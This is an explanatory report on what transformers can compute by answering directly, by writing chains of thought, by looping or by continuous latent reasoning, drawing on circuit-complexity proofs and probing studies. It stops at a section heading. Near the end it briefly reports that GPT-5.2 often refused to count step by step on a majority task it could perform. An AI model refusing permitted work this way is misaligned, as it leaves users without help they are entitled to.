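# What chain-of-thought, looped transformers and continuous latent reasoning can compute, and whether trained models use different algorithms

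## Background: four ways a transformer can compute an answer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and predicts the next one. Given a question that needs several steps of reasoning, a transformer can answer at once, generate intermediate steps as text and take that text as further input, run some of its layers several times, or feed its internal vectors back to itself. Theorists compare these methods using circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the size and depth of the logic circuits that solve them. Other researchers train models on well-understood problems and examine their internals. Theorems about what a network can compute don't establish which procedure a trained network has learned, since it may have learned a different one from the one in the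 proof.

### Layers and forward passes

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard definition of a transformer. The network turns each token into a vector and adds a code for the token's position. Each layer then updates these vectors. First, self-attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, with larger weights on those whose "keys" match its "query". A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. In language models, a mask restricts attention to the current and earlier positions. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into its prediction.

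A model's hidden states are the vectors that pass between its layers, and a forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. All positions in a layer update at the same time, and within a pass information moves only from each layer to the next. In a 12-layer network, positions can therefore exchange information 12 times per pass, however long the input is.

### The four methods

Answering directly takes one forward pass. Nothing goes back to the input, so the number of layers caps the number of dependent steps.

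With a written chain of thought (CoT), the model generates intermediate tokens and takes each one as input before it produces the next. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) defines this as a recursion on the text, where s₀ is the question and sₖ₊₁ is sₖ followed by the token that a forward pass on sₖ outputs. Software normally stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a "KV cache", so that each step computes only the newest position. The cache can be rebuilt from the text, so it holds no additional information. The new token is therefore the only part of the final layer's output that returns to the first layer, and the rest of the final hidden state is not passed back. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the capacity of a token at about 15 bits and that of a hidden state with 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers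 at about 40,960 bits. These figures are maximum capacities, and a trained model may use less.

A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, with the same weights each time. If H₀ is the sequence of token vectors and B is the block, then Hₖ₊₁ = B(Hₖ). Each loop takes the hidden states at all positions from the previous loop and recomputes them. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) analyses a version in which some layers run once before the looped block and some run once after it. Looping four layers six times gives an effective depth of 24 with the weights of only four layers, whereas an ordinary transformer of the same depth has 24 separate sets of weights. The Universal Transformer (2019) can set the number of loops during the computation, and some later models supply the original input again at each loop.

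*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced continuous thoughts with a method called Coconut. The model takes the top-layer hidden state at the newest position and uses it as the next input in place of a generated token. After a question of i tokens, the input sequence becomes e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁ and so on, where e(x) is the vector for token x and each h is one of these hidden states. Each step feeds back one vector, and the model caches earlier positions instead of recomputing them, as it does with written steps. Special tokens mark where the continuous thoughts begin and end, after which the model returns to ordinary text. Xu and Sato's formal version uses only the hidden steps and doesn't alternate them with text.

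Loops and continuous thoughts both count as latent reasoning. A loop updates the vectors at all positions without lengthening the sequence, while a continuous thought appends one position and leaves the earlier vectors unchanged.

Padding tokens, also called pause or filler tokens, are blanks added to the input. The model has them all from the start, so it processes them together in one pass. They provide more positions in which to store and combine intermediate results, but no path from the top layer back to the bottom. They are therefore not a further kind of reasoning step, though they are sometimes mistaken for one. Merrill and Sabharwal describe padding as extra width and looping as extra depth.

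| Method | What goes from one step to the next | What each step computes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Nothing: there is one step | All positions, once |
| Written chain of thought | One token | The newest position |
| Looped transformer | The hidden states of all positions | All positions, through the looped block |
| Continuous thoughts | One hidden vector | The newest position |
| Direct answer with padding | Nothing: there is one step | All positions, blanks included, once |

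A "step" takes a different amount of computation in each row. For a 100-token question, ten loops run the block on 1,000 position vectors, while writing ten tokens requires processing the original 100 positions once and then one more at a time. Xu and Sato still count a loop and a token as equal. They argue that generating a token takes little arithmetic but is slow because the hardware must fetch the cache from memory, whereas a loop makes fuller use of a parallel processor. This is a reasonable argument about latency, but it has little bearing on energy or total computation, so a finding that a task needs fewer loops than tokens compares only the number of serial steps.

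### Circuits, complexity classes and precision

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates with no cycles. Each gate computes a simple function of its input bits, such as AND, OR or NOT, and one gate outputs the answer. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way from the input bits to the answer. Size corresponds roughly to total work, and depth to the time that work takes with as much as possible done in parallel. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. Transformers match this model closely because each layer is a parallel step and the number of layers does not grow with the input.

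The circuit classes used here all allow polynomial size, meaning at most some fixed power of n. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when they may use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of any number of inputs are 1. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that TC0 includes integer multiplication, division and sorting. NC1 allows depth proportional to log n but limits each gate to two inputs. TC^k allows majority gates and depth proportional to (log n)^k. L contains the problems that an ordinary sequential computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial time.

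Under standard restrictions on how the circuits are generated, AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P. Only the first inclusion has been proved strict. Most complexity theorists believe the others are strict too, but Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that no one has even ruled out that TC0 equals P. Many claims that a transformer "cannot" solve a problem therefore depend on an unproven assumption, usually that TC0 differs from NC1.

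These results also depend on how the theorist models the arithmetic. If a transformer could compute with arbitrary real numbers, a single hidden state could hold unlimited information, which no hardware permits. With a fixed number of bits per number, attention cannot spread evenly over an input that keeps growing, and a fixed-depth transformer can compute only functions in AC0. Theorists usually compromise by letting the number of bits grow in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. This precision is just enough to write down a position in the input (20 bits for a million tokens), and it places fixed-depth transformers in TC0. Real models use a fixed format, often 16 bits, over a bounded input length, so neither assumption describes them exactly.

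Theorists also make different assumptions about the model. Xu and Sato allow a different model for each input length, with hidden vectors that may grow with the input, while Merrill and Sabharwal keep the weights fixed and add padding tokens. Two theorems about the same complexity class can therefore apply to rather different models.

### Two recurring tasks

The word problem is to find the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements. The name comes from group theory, where a "word" is a string of group elements to multiply. For example, five cups in a row hold the objects A B C D E, and we make four swaps: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 3 and 4.

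Going from left to right, one keeps track of the current arrangement:

- after swapping 1 and 2: B A C D E
- after swapping 2 and 3: B C A D E
- after swapping 4 and 5: B C A E D
- after swapping 3 and 4: B C E A D

Each line depends on the one before it, so n swaps take n steps.

Combining neighbouring swaps gives the same answer and doesn't require knowing what is in the cups. Together, the first two swaps move the cup in position 1 to position 3, the cup in 2 to 1, and the cup in 3 to 2. The last two move the cup in position 3 to 4, the cup in 4 to 5, and the cup in 5 to 3. We can work out these two combined moves at the same time, then join them to get the effect of the whole sequence: A goes from 1 to 3 and then to 4, B from 2 to 1, C from 3 to 2, D from 4 to 5, and E from 5 to 3. The row reads B C E A D. Four swaps take two rounds of combining, 64 take six, and 1,024 take ten.

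This pairwise procedure is called a parallel scan, and it works because the way the rearrangements are grouped does not affect the result. Combining four rearrangements into one takes three compositions with either method, but the pairwise method finishes in two steps instead of three because it does the first two compositions at the same time. Its intermediate results are rules for rearranging the objects, whereas the serial method's are arrangements of the objects, and this difference makes it possible to tell the two methods apart inside a trained network.

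The difficulty depends on the number of cups. With two cups, one only needs to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even. This problem, called parity, is in TC0. Three cups also have a constant-depth solution, which uses counting. With five or more cups, the word problem is NC1-complete, meaning that it is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 reduces to it. If a TC0 circuit could solve it, TC0 and NC1 would be equal. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) extends the result to video by showing that one can film the required sequences of swaps with identical objects. If the objects look different, the difficulty disappears because a viewer can find the target in the last frame.

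The other task, graph reachability, is to decide whether a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links, contains a path from one given node to another. Suppose S links to A and B, A links to C, B links to D, and D links to T. Then T is reachable from S through B and D. A serial search might follow S, A, C to a dead end, then go back and find S, B, D, T. A breadth-first search extends all paths together. It reaches A and B in the first round, C and D in the second, and T in the third.

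This problem also has a pairwise method. It starts with all pairs of nodes joined by at most one link and combines them to find the pairs joined by at most two, which adds S to C, S to D and B to T. A second round covers paths of up to four links and adds S to T. Each round doubles the path length covered, so about log n rounds are enough for n nodes. But the method needs space for n² entries, one for each pair of nodes, which is 36 for this graph and a million for a graph of 1,000 nodes.

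Reachability lies in TC1 and is complete for NL, the variant of L in which the machine may guess and accepts if any sequence of guesses succeeds. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses this kind of problem as evidence of what bounded-depth transformers cannot decide directly, again under standard conjectures. Reachability is also useful for studying which algorithm a model uses, because serial search, breadth-first search and pairwise joining leave quite different intermediate results.

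### Expressivity, learnability and the algorithm in use

Expressivity concerns what a transformer can compute under some setting of its weights. A positive result is usually a construction: the theorist chooses weights by hand and proves that they work. This shows that a solution exists, but leaves open whether any training procedure would find it. Negative results apply more directly to trained models, because a limit that holds for every setting of the weights also holds for the trained ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives such bounds on what a transformer can do without the content of its chain, "no matter how it is trained".

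The negative results do not rule out a model that solves the five-cup problem at short lengths, because NC1-completeness is about inputs that grow without limit. Combining a sequence of 100 permutations in pairs takes only seven rounds, which a dozen layers could fit in one pass.

Learnability concerns whether a given training procedure finds weights that solve the problem. Xu and Sato prove that loops and continuous thoughts have the same power under their assumptions, but they found looped models easier to train and used only those in their experiments. The two-cup problem, parity, is in TC0, but Liu and Lee cite a series of earlier studies in which models needed supervision on intermediate steps, or a written chain, to handle sequences longer than those in training.

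Accuracy alone does not reveal which algorithm the trained weights run. Liu and Lee examined cup-game clips in an existing video test, on which Google's Gemini-3-Pro had scored 80 per cent. In many clips, a distinctive or transparent cup revealed the answer. On the 65 clips with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, the score fell to 31 per cent, close to chance. The model had been using a shortcut, a method that avoids the step-by-step procedure. This shortcut was only a heuristic, but others are exact, such as pairwise composition, which avoids following the swaps one by one.

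In this report, two models use different algorithms if their answers depend on different intermediate results, or on the same results computed in a different order. We have to state the level of detail at which we compare them, because two networks with different weights may carry out the same procedure. Models can also use the same algorithm in different formats. For example, a model that writes down the arrangement of the cups after every swap and a looped model that updates the arrangement in its hidden states once per loop both apply the swaps one at a time. If the looped model combines neighbouring swaps instead, it uses a different algorithm.

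Researchers use two main tools to find out. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the current arrangement of the cups, from a model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the model does, by copying hidden states from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

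Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, applied both to the word problem with three objects and with five. They trained small language models, mostly Pythia with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 permutations to predict the correct arrangement after each permutation. Before looking inside the models, they worked out the pattern each candidate algorithm should produce. Under serial composition, a probe could read the correct arrangement at a few more positions with each layer, so its accuracy would rise linearly. Under pairwise composition, the number of solved positions would double with each layer.

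Probing and patching both showed the doubling pattern in the trained models, which fell into two groups. Some composed permutations pairwise throughout. Others computed parity in the early layers, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and used a pairwise procedure for the rest. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which group a model fell into. The purely pairwise models generally performed better on sequences longer than those in training. Li and colleagues found no sign of serial composition, or of the constant-depth method that exists for three objects. So transformers that answer directly can learn different algorithms for the same task, and training can fail to find a shallower solution that theory shows to exist.

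*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) applies the same approach to latent reasoning. It uses pairs of reachability problems that differ in their links at a chosen distance from the start, and transplants the latent state at a given step from one problem into the other. If a model extends its search by one link per step, a difference near the start should affect the answer from an early step onwards, and a more distant difference only from a later step. One of the latent-reasoning models showed this pattern clearly, and a control model with pause tokens did not.

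Li and colleagues call such patterns necessary but not sufficient for the algorithm in question. A mismatch can rule out a candidate, but a match doesn't confirm it, because another procedure, perhaps one nobody has described yet, could produce the same readings.

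## Proofs about a single forward pass and written chain of thought

Between 2022 and 2024, theorists proved two results that most later work builds on. A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC0, whatever its weights, while one that writes a long enough chain of thought can solve every problem in P. Since then, they have mostly studied how long the chain has to be.

### Why one forward pass stays within TC0

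The proof builds a circuit that simulates the transformer layer by layer. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, vectors of fixed width, and c log n bits for each number, where n is the input length and logarithms are base 2.

Any function of c log n bits has a polynomial-size circuit of constant depth, because the function has only n^c possible inputs and the circuit can work as a lookup table. The circuit has one AND gate for each input on which the answer is 1, and an OR gate that combines their outputs. For n = 1,024 tokens and c = 2, the table has about a million rows.

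At fixed width, the vector at each position takes a constant multiple of log n bits. Lookup tables can therefore compute the queries, keys and values at every position, the attention score for every pair of positions, and the output of the feed-forward network. The circuit has a separate copy of the table for each position or pair, and the copies run in parallel.

The weighted average in attention does not fit into a lookup table, because it may depend on all n vectors at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta identify this average as the step that requires majority gates. With suitable constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of n bits are 1. The circuit counts the 1s by running this test for every k in parallel and finding the k for which the test succeeds while the test for k + 1 fails. To add n numbers, it counts the 1s in each column of bits in the same way, then uses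 a constant number of further layers to handle the carries. The sum again has only about log n bits, so another lookup table can divide it by the total weight.

Each transformer layer thus becomes a constant-depth circuit. Stacking a fixed number of these gives a circuit of constant depth and size polynomial in n, which places the transformer in TC0. The bound still holds if the width of the vectors grows polynomially with n, although the calculations within a position then need majority gates too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that transformers of that width can compute everything in TC0, so the bound is exact at that width.

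This circuit adds all the numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Real hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 1 to 1,000 ten times gives 1,000, but adding the ten 1s together first gives 1,010. Li and colleagues pointed out that most earlier proofs did not account for this. They showed that the TC0 bound still holds with rounding at every step if the numbers have a fixed binary point. They left the question open for floating-point numbers with logarithmic precision.

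### Five objects, and the shortcuts for fewer

S5 is the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. In its yes-or-no form, the word problem for S5 is to decide whether a sequence of permutations returns every object to its starting place. In 1986, David Barrington proved that a constant-depth circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into this problem.

His construction encodes a logical condition as a list of moves. Suppose one list has the combined effect of permutation a if condition p is true and no effect if p is false. A second list does the same for condition q and permutation b. The construction carries out the first list, then the second, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. If p is false, only the second list and its reversal remain, and they cancel. If q is false, the first list and its reversal cancel in the same way. If both are true, the effect is "a, b, undo a,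 undo b", which is called the commutator of a and b.

With five objects, we can let a move the object in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and let b follow the cycle 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. Their commutator follows the cycle 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, so the combined list encodes "p and q". Because its effect is again a cycle through all five places, the list can be used in the next gate. Adding "undo a" to the end of a list for p turns it into a list for "not p". Each level of AND gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth c log n becomes a list of at most n^(2c) moves, which is polynomial in n.

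A TC0 circuit for the S5 word problem, combined with this translation, would therefore solve every problem in NC1. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve the S5 word problem for inputs of every length.

The theorem implies that any given architecture fails at some input length, but does not determine that length. Real models' inputs may be short enough for pairwise composition in one pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a bounded context window, and composing that many permutations in pairs takes only eighteen rounds.

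Barrington's trick fails with fewer than five objects. Two objects have only one swap, so the commutator has no effect. With three, every commutator is a rotation, and rotations commute, so a second round of commutators has no effect. A group is called solvable if repeated commutators have no effect after a fixed number of rounds. The permutations of four objects also form a solvable group, but those of five do not.

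The same structure provides an exact shortcut. Put three cups in a circle. Every rearrangement is a rotation by zero, one or two places, which may be followed by one fixed reflection. A reflection reverses the direction of all later rotations. To find the combined effect of a sequence, we can proceed in two stages:

1. For each move, count the reflections before it and note whether the number is odd or even.
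2. Add up all the rotations modulo 3, with a minus sign where the number was odd. The total number of reflections decides whether a reflection remains at the end.

Suppose the moves are "rotate by one and reflect", "rotate by one", and "rotate by two and reflect". The rotations sum to 1 − 1 − 2 = −2, which is 1 modulo 3, and the two reflections cancel, so the combined effect is a rotation by one place. The two stages are both counting, which averaging attention can do in a constant number of layers for any sequence length. Four objects need three such stages. Li and colleagues credit the simplest case, addition modulo a fixed number, to a 2022 paper by Bingbin Liu and coauthors.

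### What a written token adds

When a model writes a token, it feeds a result from the top layer back to the first, so the result can pass through all the layers again. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A 12-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer can run 101 passes in sequence, for a total of 1,212 sequential layer applications instead of 12.

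*Towards Revealing the Mystery Behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to specific tasks, including modular arithmetic and dynamic programming, that bounded-depth transformers probably cannot solve directly. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) then described in general how chain length determines what a transformer can compute.

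Their basic construction shows that a transformer can imitate a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. The cup game is an example, with the 120 arrangements as states. For the four swaps used earlier, starting from A B C D E, the model reads a start marker and the swaps, writes the initial arrangement, and then writes one new arrangement per step.

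| Arrangement the model reads | Result of the counting head | Swap it looks up | Arrangement it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 1 | positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| B A C D E | 1/2 | positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| B C A D E | 1/3 | positions 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| B C A E D | 1/4 | positions 3 and 4 | B C E A D |

At each step, one attention head determines which swap comes next. It averages over the start marker and the arrangements before the current one, giving the marker the value 1 and everything else 0. At the third step there are three such tokens, so the average is 1/3. The model computes the position of each swap in the input in the same way, so the third swap also carries the value 1/3.

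A second head then finds the swap whose value matches. It turns each value x into the direction of the vector (x, 1) and compares two directions by their inner product, which is 1 only if they are identical. Finally, the feed-forward network looks up the next arrangement in a table of arrangements and swaps.

This lookup depends on distinguishing scores that are very close together. At the third step, the correct swap scores exactly 1 and the fourth swap scores 0.997. By position 100, the difference between neighbours is about five billionths, which takes about 28 bits to represent. The number of bits still grows only in proportion to log n, so the theorem holds. In a 16-bit format, however, the two scores would be the same, so a real model that tracks a hundred swaps must locate the correct swap in some other way.

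Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that a head attends only to the highest-scoring positions, and that each layer can normalise selected parts of a vector separately, which goes slightly beyond standard designs.

The written text also does not establish that a trained model follows this procedure. At such short lengths, a model could compute each arrangement directly from the swaps, by combining them in pairs, and ignore the arrangements it has already written. To find out, researchers would have to alter one line and see whether the later lines change.

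### From automata to polynomial time

The same method extends to Turing machines, the standard model of a sequential computer, which read and write symbols on a tape. The transformer cannot store the whole tape in one token, so each token records only what changed: the new state, the symbol written and the direction the machine's head moved. Attention recovers the symbol under the head by adding up the past movements to find the head's position, then looking up what the machine wrote the last time the head was there. A chain of t tokens can therefore simulate t steps of a Turing machine.

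In the other direction, Merrill and Sabharwal limit what a chain of t tokens can achieve. A Turing machine can imitate the transformer by comparing all pairs of tokens, which takes about (n + t)² steps, apart from logarithmic factors. It can also save memory by storing only the written tokens and recomputing everything else, which takes space proportional to t + log n. These bounds give different results for different chain lengths:

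- With about log n steps, a transformer stays within L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory. It cannot solve graph reachability unless L equals NL.
- With about n steps, it can recognise every regular language, meaning every language that a finite automaton recognises. It cannot go beyond the context-sensitive languages, which are those recognisable with nondeterministic linear memory.
- With about n² steps, it can decide graph reachability by depth-first search.
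- With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

Some of the benefit of writing a chain of thought can be proved without any conjecture. The time bound implies that a fixed-width transformer that answers directly can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve in about n² steps. The time hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, shows that some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in substantially fewer, and a transformer that writes a chain of length n³ can solve those. Only the claim about S5 requires the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1.

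Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Jiang and colleagues proved in 2026 that transformers with ordinary softmax attention and logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought can be as long as necessary. Earlier proofs of this kind needed hard or averaging attention and unlimited precision.

### Chains that evaluate circuits

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using circuits. They proved that a transformer can evaluate any circuit with T gates in T written steps, if T is polynomial in n. The transformer needs only a constant number of bits per value and vectors whose width grows with log n.

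The construction stores the circuit's wiring in the position codes. Each code specifies the type of the next gate and which two earlier values feed it. Attention retrieves those values, the feed-forward network applies the gate, and the model writes the resulting bit. For example, if the circuit computes "x₂ and not x₁" and the input is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the model first writes 1 for "not x₁", then retrieves this 1 and x₂ and writes 1 as the answer. Deep circuits are no harder, because each gate's value returns to the first layer before the next gate uses it.

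This theorem does not assume growing precision, but it allows a different set of position codes for each input length. With polynomially many steps, the model therefore reaches P/poly, the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits. P/poly contains problems that no single program can solve, because no program has to be able to generate the circuits for every length. Merrill and Sabharwal use one transformer for all lengths and get P. The difference between the two classes comes from this modelling choice, not from written reasoning.

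Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks: modular addition, composing permutations in S5, repeated squaring, and evaluating circuits. Some models learned only the final answer, and others learned to write the intermediate results. A control group had to predict the intermediate results as labels at the input positions but could not read them back. This control tests whether a chain helps only by supplying more training data.

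On S5, models without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Models with a chain did far better at low depth and also beat the control group on the three tasks believed to be serial. On modular addition, shallow control models did well at moderate lengths.

The results fit the theory, but the TC0 theorem alone cannot explain failures on short sequences, since the larger models of Li, Guo and Andreas handled 100 permutations in one pass. The small models' depth and training must account for part of the difference.

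### Why logarithmically many steps are not enough

Li and colleagues also showed that a logarithmic-precision transformer stays within TC0 when it writes a chain of about log n tokens, at least with their fixed-point arithmetic. This improves on Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound of L. The proof replaces the chain with a circuit that tries all possible chains at once.

Suppose the model writes T = c log n tokens from a vocabulary of V symbols and always chooses the most probable token. There are V^T = n^(c log V) possible chains, which is polynomial in n because c and V are fixed, so the circuit can have a separate branch for each chain.

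The branch for the candidate chain z₁, …, z_T runs a TC0 circuit for each i that computes one forward pass on the input followed by z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁ and checks whether the output is zᵢ. These checks can run in parallel because the candidate already supplies all the tokens. An AND gate accepts the branch if every check succeeds, which happens only for the chain that the model would have written. Each branch also runs the final pass, which computes the answer, and an OR gate over all branches selects the answer from the accepted branch. The circuit needs only a constant number of layers more than a single forward pass, so the result is in TC0.

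With a two-symbol vocabulary and an input of n = 1,024 bits, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible chains of 20 tokens, which is n². For chains of n tokens there are 2^n possibilities, so the circuit would be exponentially large and the argument no longer applies.

The polynomial can be enormous for a real model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is about 2^17, so even ten tokens allow about 2^170 chains. Short chains may therefore still help a model of fixed size greatly in practice. The theorem only rules out that they let transformers solve new problems at all input lengths.

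For the S5 word problem, the chain must therefore grow faster than log n if TC0 differs from NC1, and the automaton construction shows that about n tokens are enough. The minimum length could lie between these bounds. If the vectors are wide enough for each step to compute any TC0 function, one lookup table can compose a block of about log n permutations, because the block can be described in a constant multiple of log n bits. The model can then write one arrangement per block, which reduces the chain to about n / log n tokens.

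### Lower bounds that require linear chains

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved linear lower bounds in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* without relying on any complexity conjecture. They instead assumed unique hard attention, in which each head reads only the one position with the highest score.

The bounds don't follow immediately from this restriction, because a single hard-attention head can compute the AND of n bits by attending to a 0 if there is one, even though every bit may matter. The proof has to show that for other problems the heads can't find the relevant information so easily.

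The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to those bits instead of the free ones. A probabilistic argument shows that we can leave, for example, 90 percent of the bits free and still ensure that each hidden vector depends on at most a constant number of them. We then go through the chain token by token and fix the few free bits that each token depends on. For a chain of T tokens, this fixes at most a constant multiple of T more bits. If T grows more slowly than the input length n, then for large n some bits are still free after the whole chain and the answer are determined. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any bit changes the answer. So a chain for parity must have length at least proportional to n.

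The same method gives linear lower bounds on chain length for the middle bit of a product and for the median of a list. For reachability in a graph with |E| links and |V| nodes, the chain's length must grow at least in proportion to |E| log |V|. Amiri and colleagues constructed chains that match all these bounds up to a logarithmic factor.

They found that regular languages fall into two groups. A hard-attention transformer needs no chain of thought for languages in AC0, but for all others it needs a chain whose length grows linearly with the input. The second group includes the S5 word problem and parity. However, parity is in TC0, and an attention head that can average over the whole input can count its 1s. Parity therefore requires a linear chain here because hard attention doesn't allow this averaging.

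Amiri and colleagues defend their assumption with evidence that attention heads in trained language models often attend to few positions, and that trained transformers do poorly on parity for long inputs. In their experiments, small transformers learned parity on inputs of up to 500 bits when the chain included every intermediate parity, or at least every third one, but not when it included far fewer. This suggests training can shorten the chain by a constant factor. The bounds apply to the worst input of each length. The paper leaves open whether a less restrictive model of attention would allow much shorter chains that transformers can also learn.

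*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) instead limits communication, using a model called a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). For any split of the input into a prefix and a suffix, the model can produce the next token using the entire suffix, a summary of the prefix computed without access to the suffix, and a few individual tokens from the prefix. The number of bits in the summary and the number of retrieved tokens are both fixed. Computation on either side of the split is unlimited.

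Majority is the problem of deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s. A longer prefix has more possible counts of 1s, so two prefixes with different counts must eventually have the same summary. If the chain is too short, two such prefixes can be chosen so that the summary and the individually retrieved tokens are the same at every step. The model then writes the same chain and gives the same answer for both, even when adding the same suffix to each makes the correct answers differ.

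Tomlinson and colleagues used this method to prove that majority needs a chain of linear length and that reachability needs one at least proportional to the number of links. They also proved a linear lower bound for checking whether a list contains two numbers that add up to zero with the last one, modulo a given number.

A BAPO can solve parity without a chain, however, because the summary needs only one bit. The same reasoning applies to the S5 word problem, where seven bits are enough to name the prefix's combined permutation. The three models of attention therefore disagree about which problems require writing:

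| Problem | Averaging attention, logarithmic precision, wide vectors | Hard attention | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | No chain | Linear chain | No chain |
| Majority | No chain | Linear chain | Linear chain |
| S5 word problem | More than log n, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Linear chain | No chain |
| Reachability | More than log n, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | At least of order \|E\| log \|V\| | At least of order \|E\| |

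The hard-attention entry for majority follows from the argument of Amiri and colleagues, because fixing a tenth of the bits cannot determine the majority. Reachability is the only task that needs a chain of thought that grows with the input under all three sets of assumptions, so it is the firmest basis for predictions about real transformers.

Some hard problems in the BAPO model need less than a linear chain. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to visit. Following k pointers takes k tokens, however long the list is. The original BAPO model can also solve any yes-or-no problem, including undecidable ones, by first writing out a second copy of the input. One side of the cut then always contains a complete copy and can use its unlimited computational power to find the answer. To get realistic upper bounds, Tomlinson and colleagues required that a BAPO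 with the same limits be able to compute the summary.

They also tested two commercial language models on majority, reachability and the sum task, with size parameters from 5 to 101 and 500 examples per size. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 quickly fell to chance accuracy as the problems grew. With reasoning, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly linearly with problem size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens at the largest size on majority and the sum task, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75 per cent.

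The models' token use grows linearly with problem size, but this does not prove that they need that many tokens. When the researchers switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked for a visible chain of exactly 50 or 100 words, accuracy on reachability and the sum task improved only partly. With 200 words, it was nearly perfect even at the largest size, which suggests that the model's usual reasoning is considerably longer than necessary. On majority, GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total, so a model may not use a procedure even when it can theoretically carry it out. Six problem sizes up to 101 are also too few to establish how the number of tokens needed grows.

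### More steps solve more problems

The bounds above concern particular problems. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved a more general result about chain length. Let CoT(r) be the class of problems that transformers can solve with chains of length proportional to r(n). If r(n) is at least n and grows in a sufficiently regular way, then CoT(r) is strictly smaller than CoT(r^(1+ε)) for every ε > 0. For example, transformers can solve some problems with chains of length n^1.01 that they cannot solve with chains of length n.

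The proof starts from Merrill and Sabharwal's simulations, which translate chains into Turing machine time and back. If TIME(t) is the class of problems a Turing machine solves in time proportional to t, then

CoT(n) ⊆ TIME(n³) ⊆ CoT(n³) ⊆ TIME(n⁹) ⊆ CoT(n⁹).

The time hierarchy theorem shows that TIME(n³) is strictly smaller than TIME(n⁹), so CoT(n) is strictly smaller than CoT(n⁹). This step relies on no unproven conjecture, but the two lengths are far apart.

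Le and colleagues close the gap by padding the input. Suppose, for contradiction, that chains of length n and n^1.5 had the same power. Take a problem that needs m² steps on inputs of length m, and add about m^(4/3) blanks to each input. The padded input has length N, which is roughly m^(4/3), so m² steps is about N^1.5. By assumption, a second transformer can then solve the padded problem in about N steps. A third transformer can take the original input, write the blanks itself as the first part of its chain, and continue like the second. It needs only about m^(4/3) steps, which is fewer than m^1.5.

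So if n and n^1.5 were equal in power, n² would have the same power too. Repeating the argument extends the equality to n³, n⁵ and then n⁹, which contradicts the earlier result. Most of the technical work is making a transformer write the right number of blanks and ignore them where necessary.

The theorem assumes logarithmic precision, attention that averages only over the highest-scoring positions, and position codes that include quantities calculated from the input length. It guarantees that suitable problems exist but does not give a natural example. The case of chains shorter than the input remains open. Because the classes ignore constant factors, the theorem also does not show whether a model limited to 20,000 tokens can solve more problems than one limited to 10,000.

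## Constructions that replace written steps with loops

Written tokens and loops both feed results from the top layer back into the first. Theorists have therefore asked whether loops can replace written steps, and what that would require. They have answered by constructing looped transformers with hand-chosen weights.

### A looped transformer as a computer

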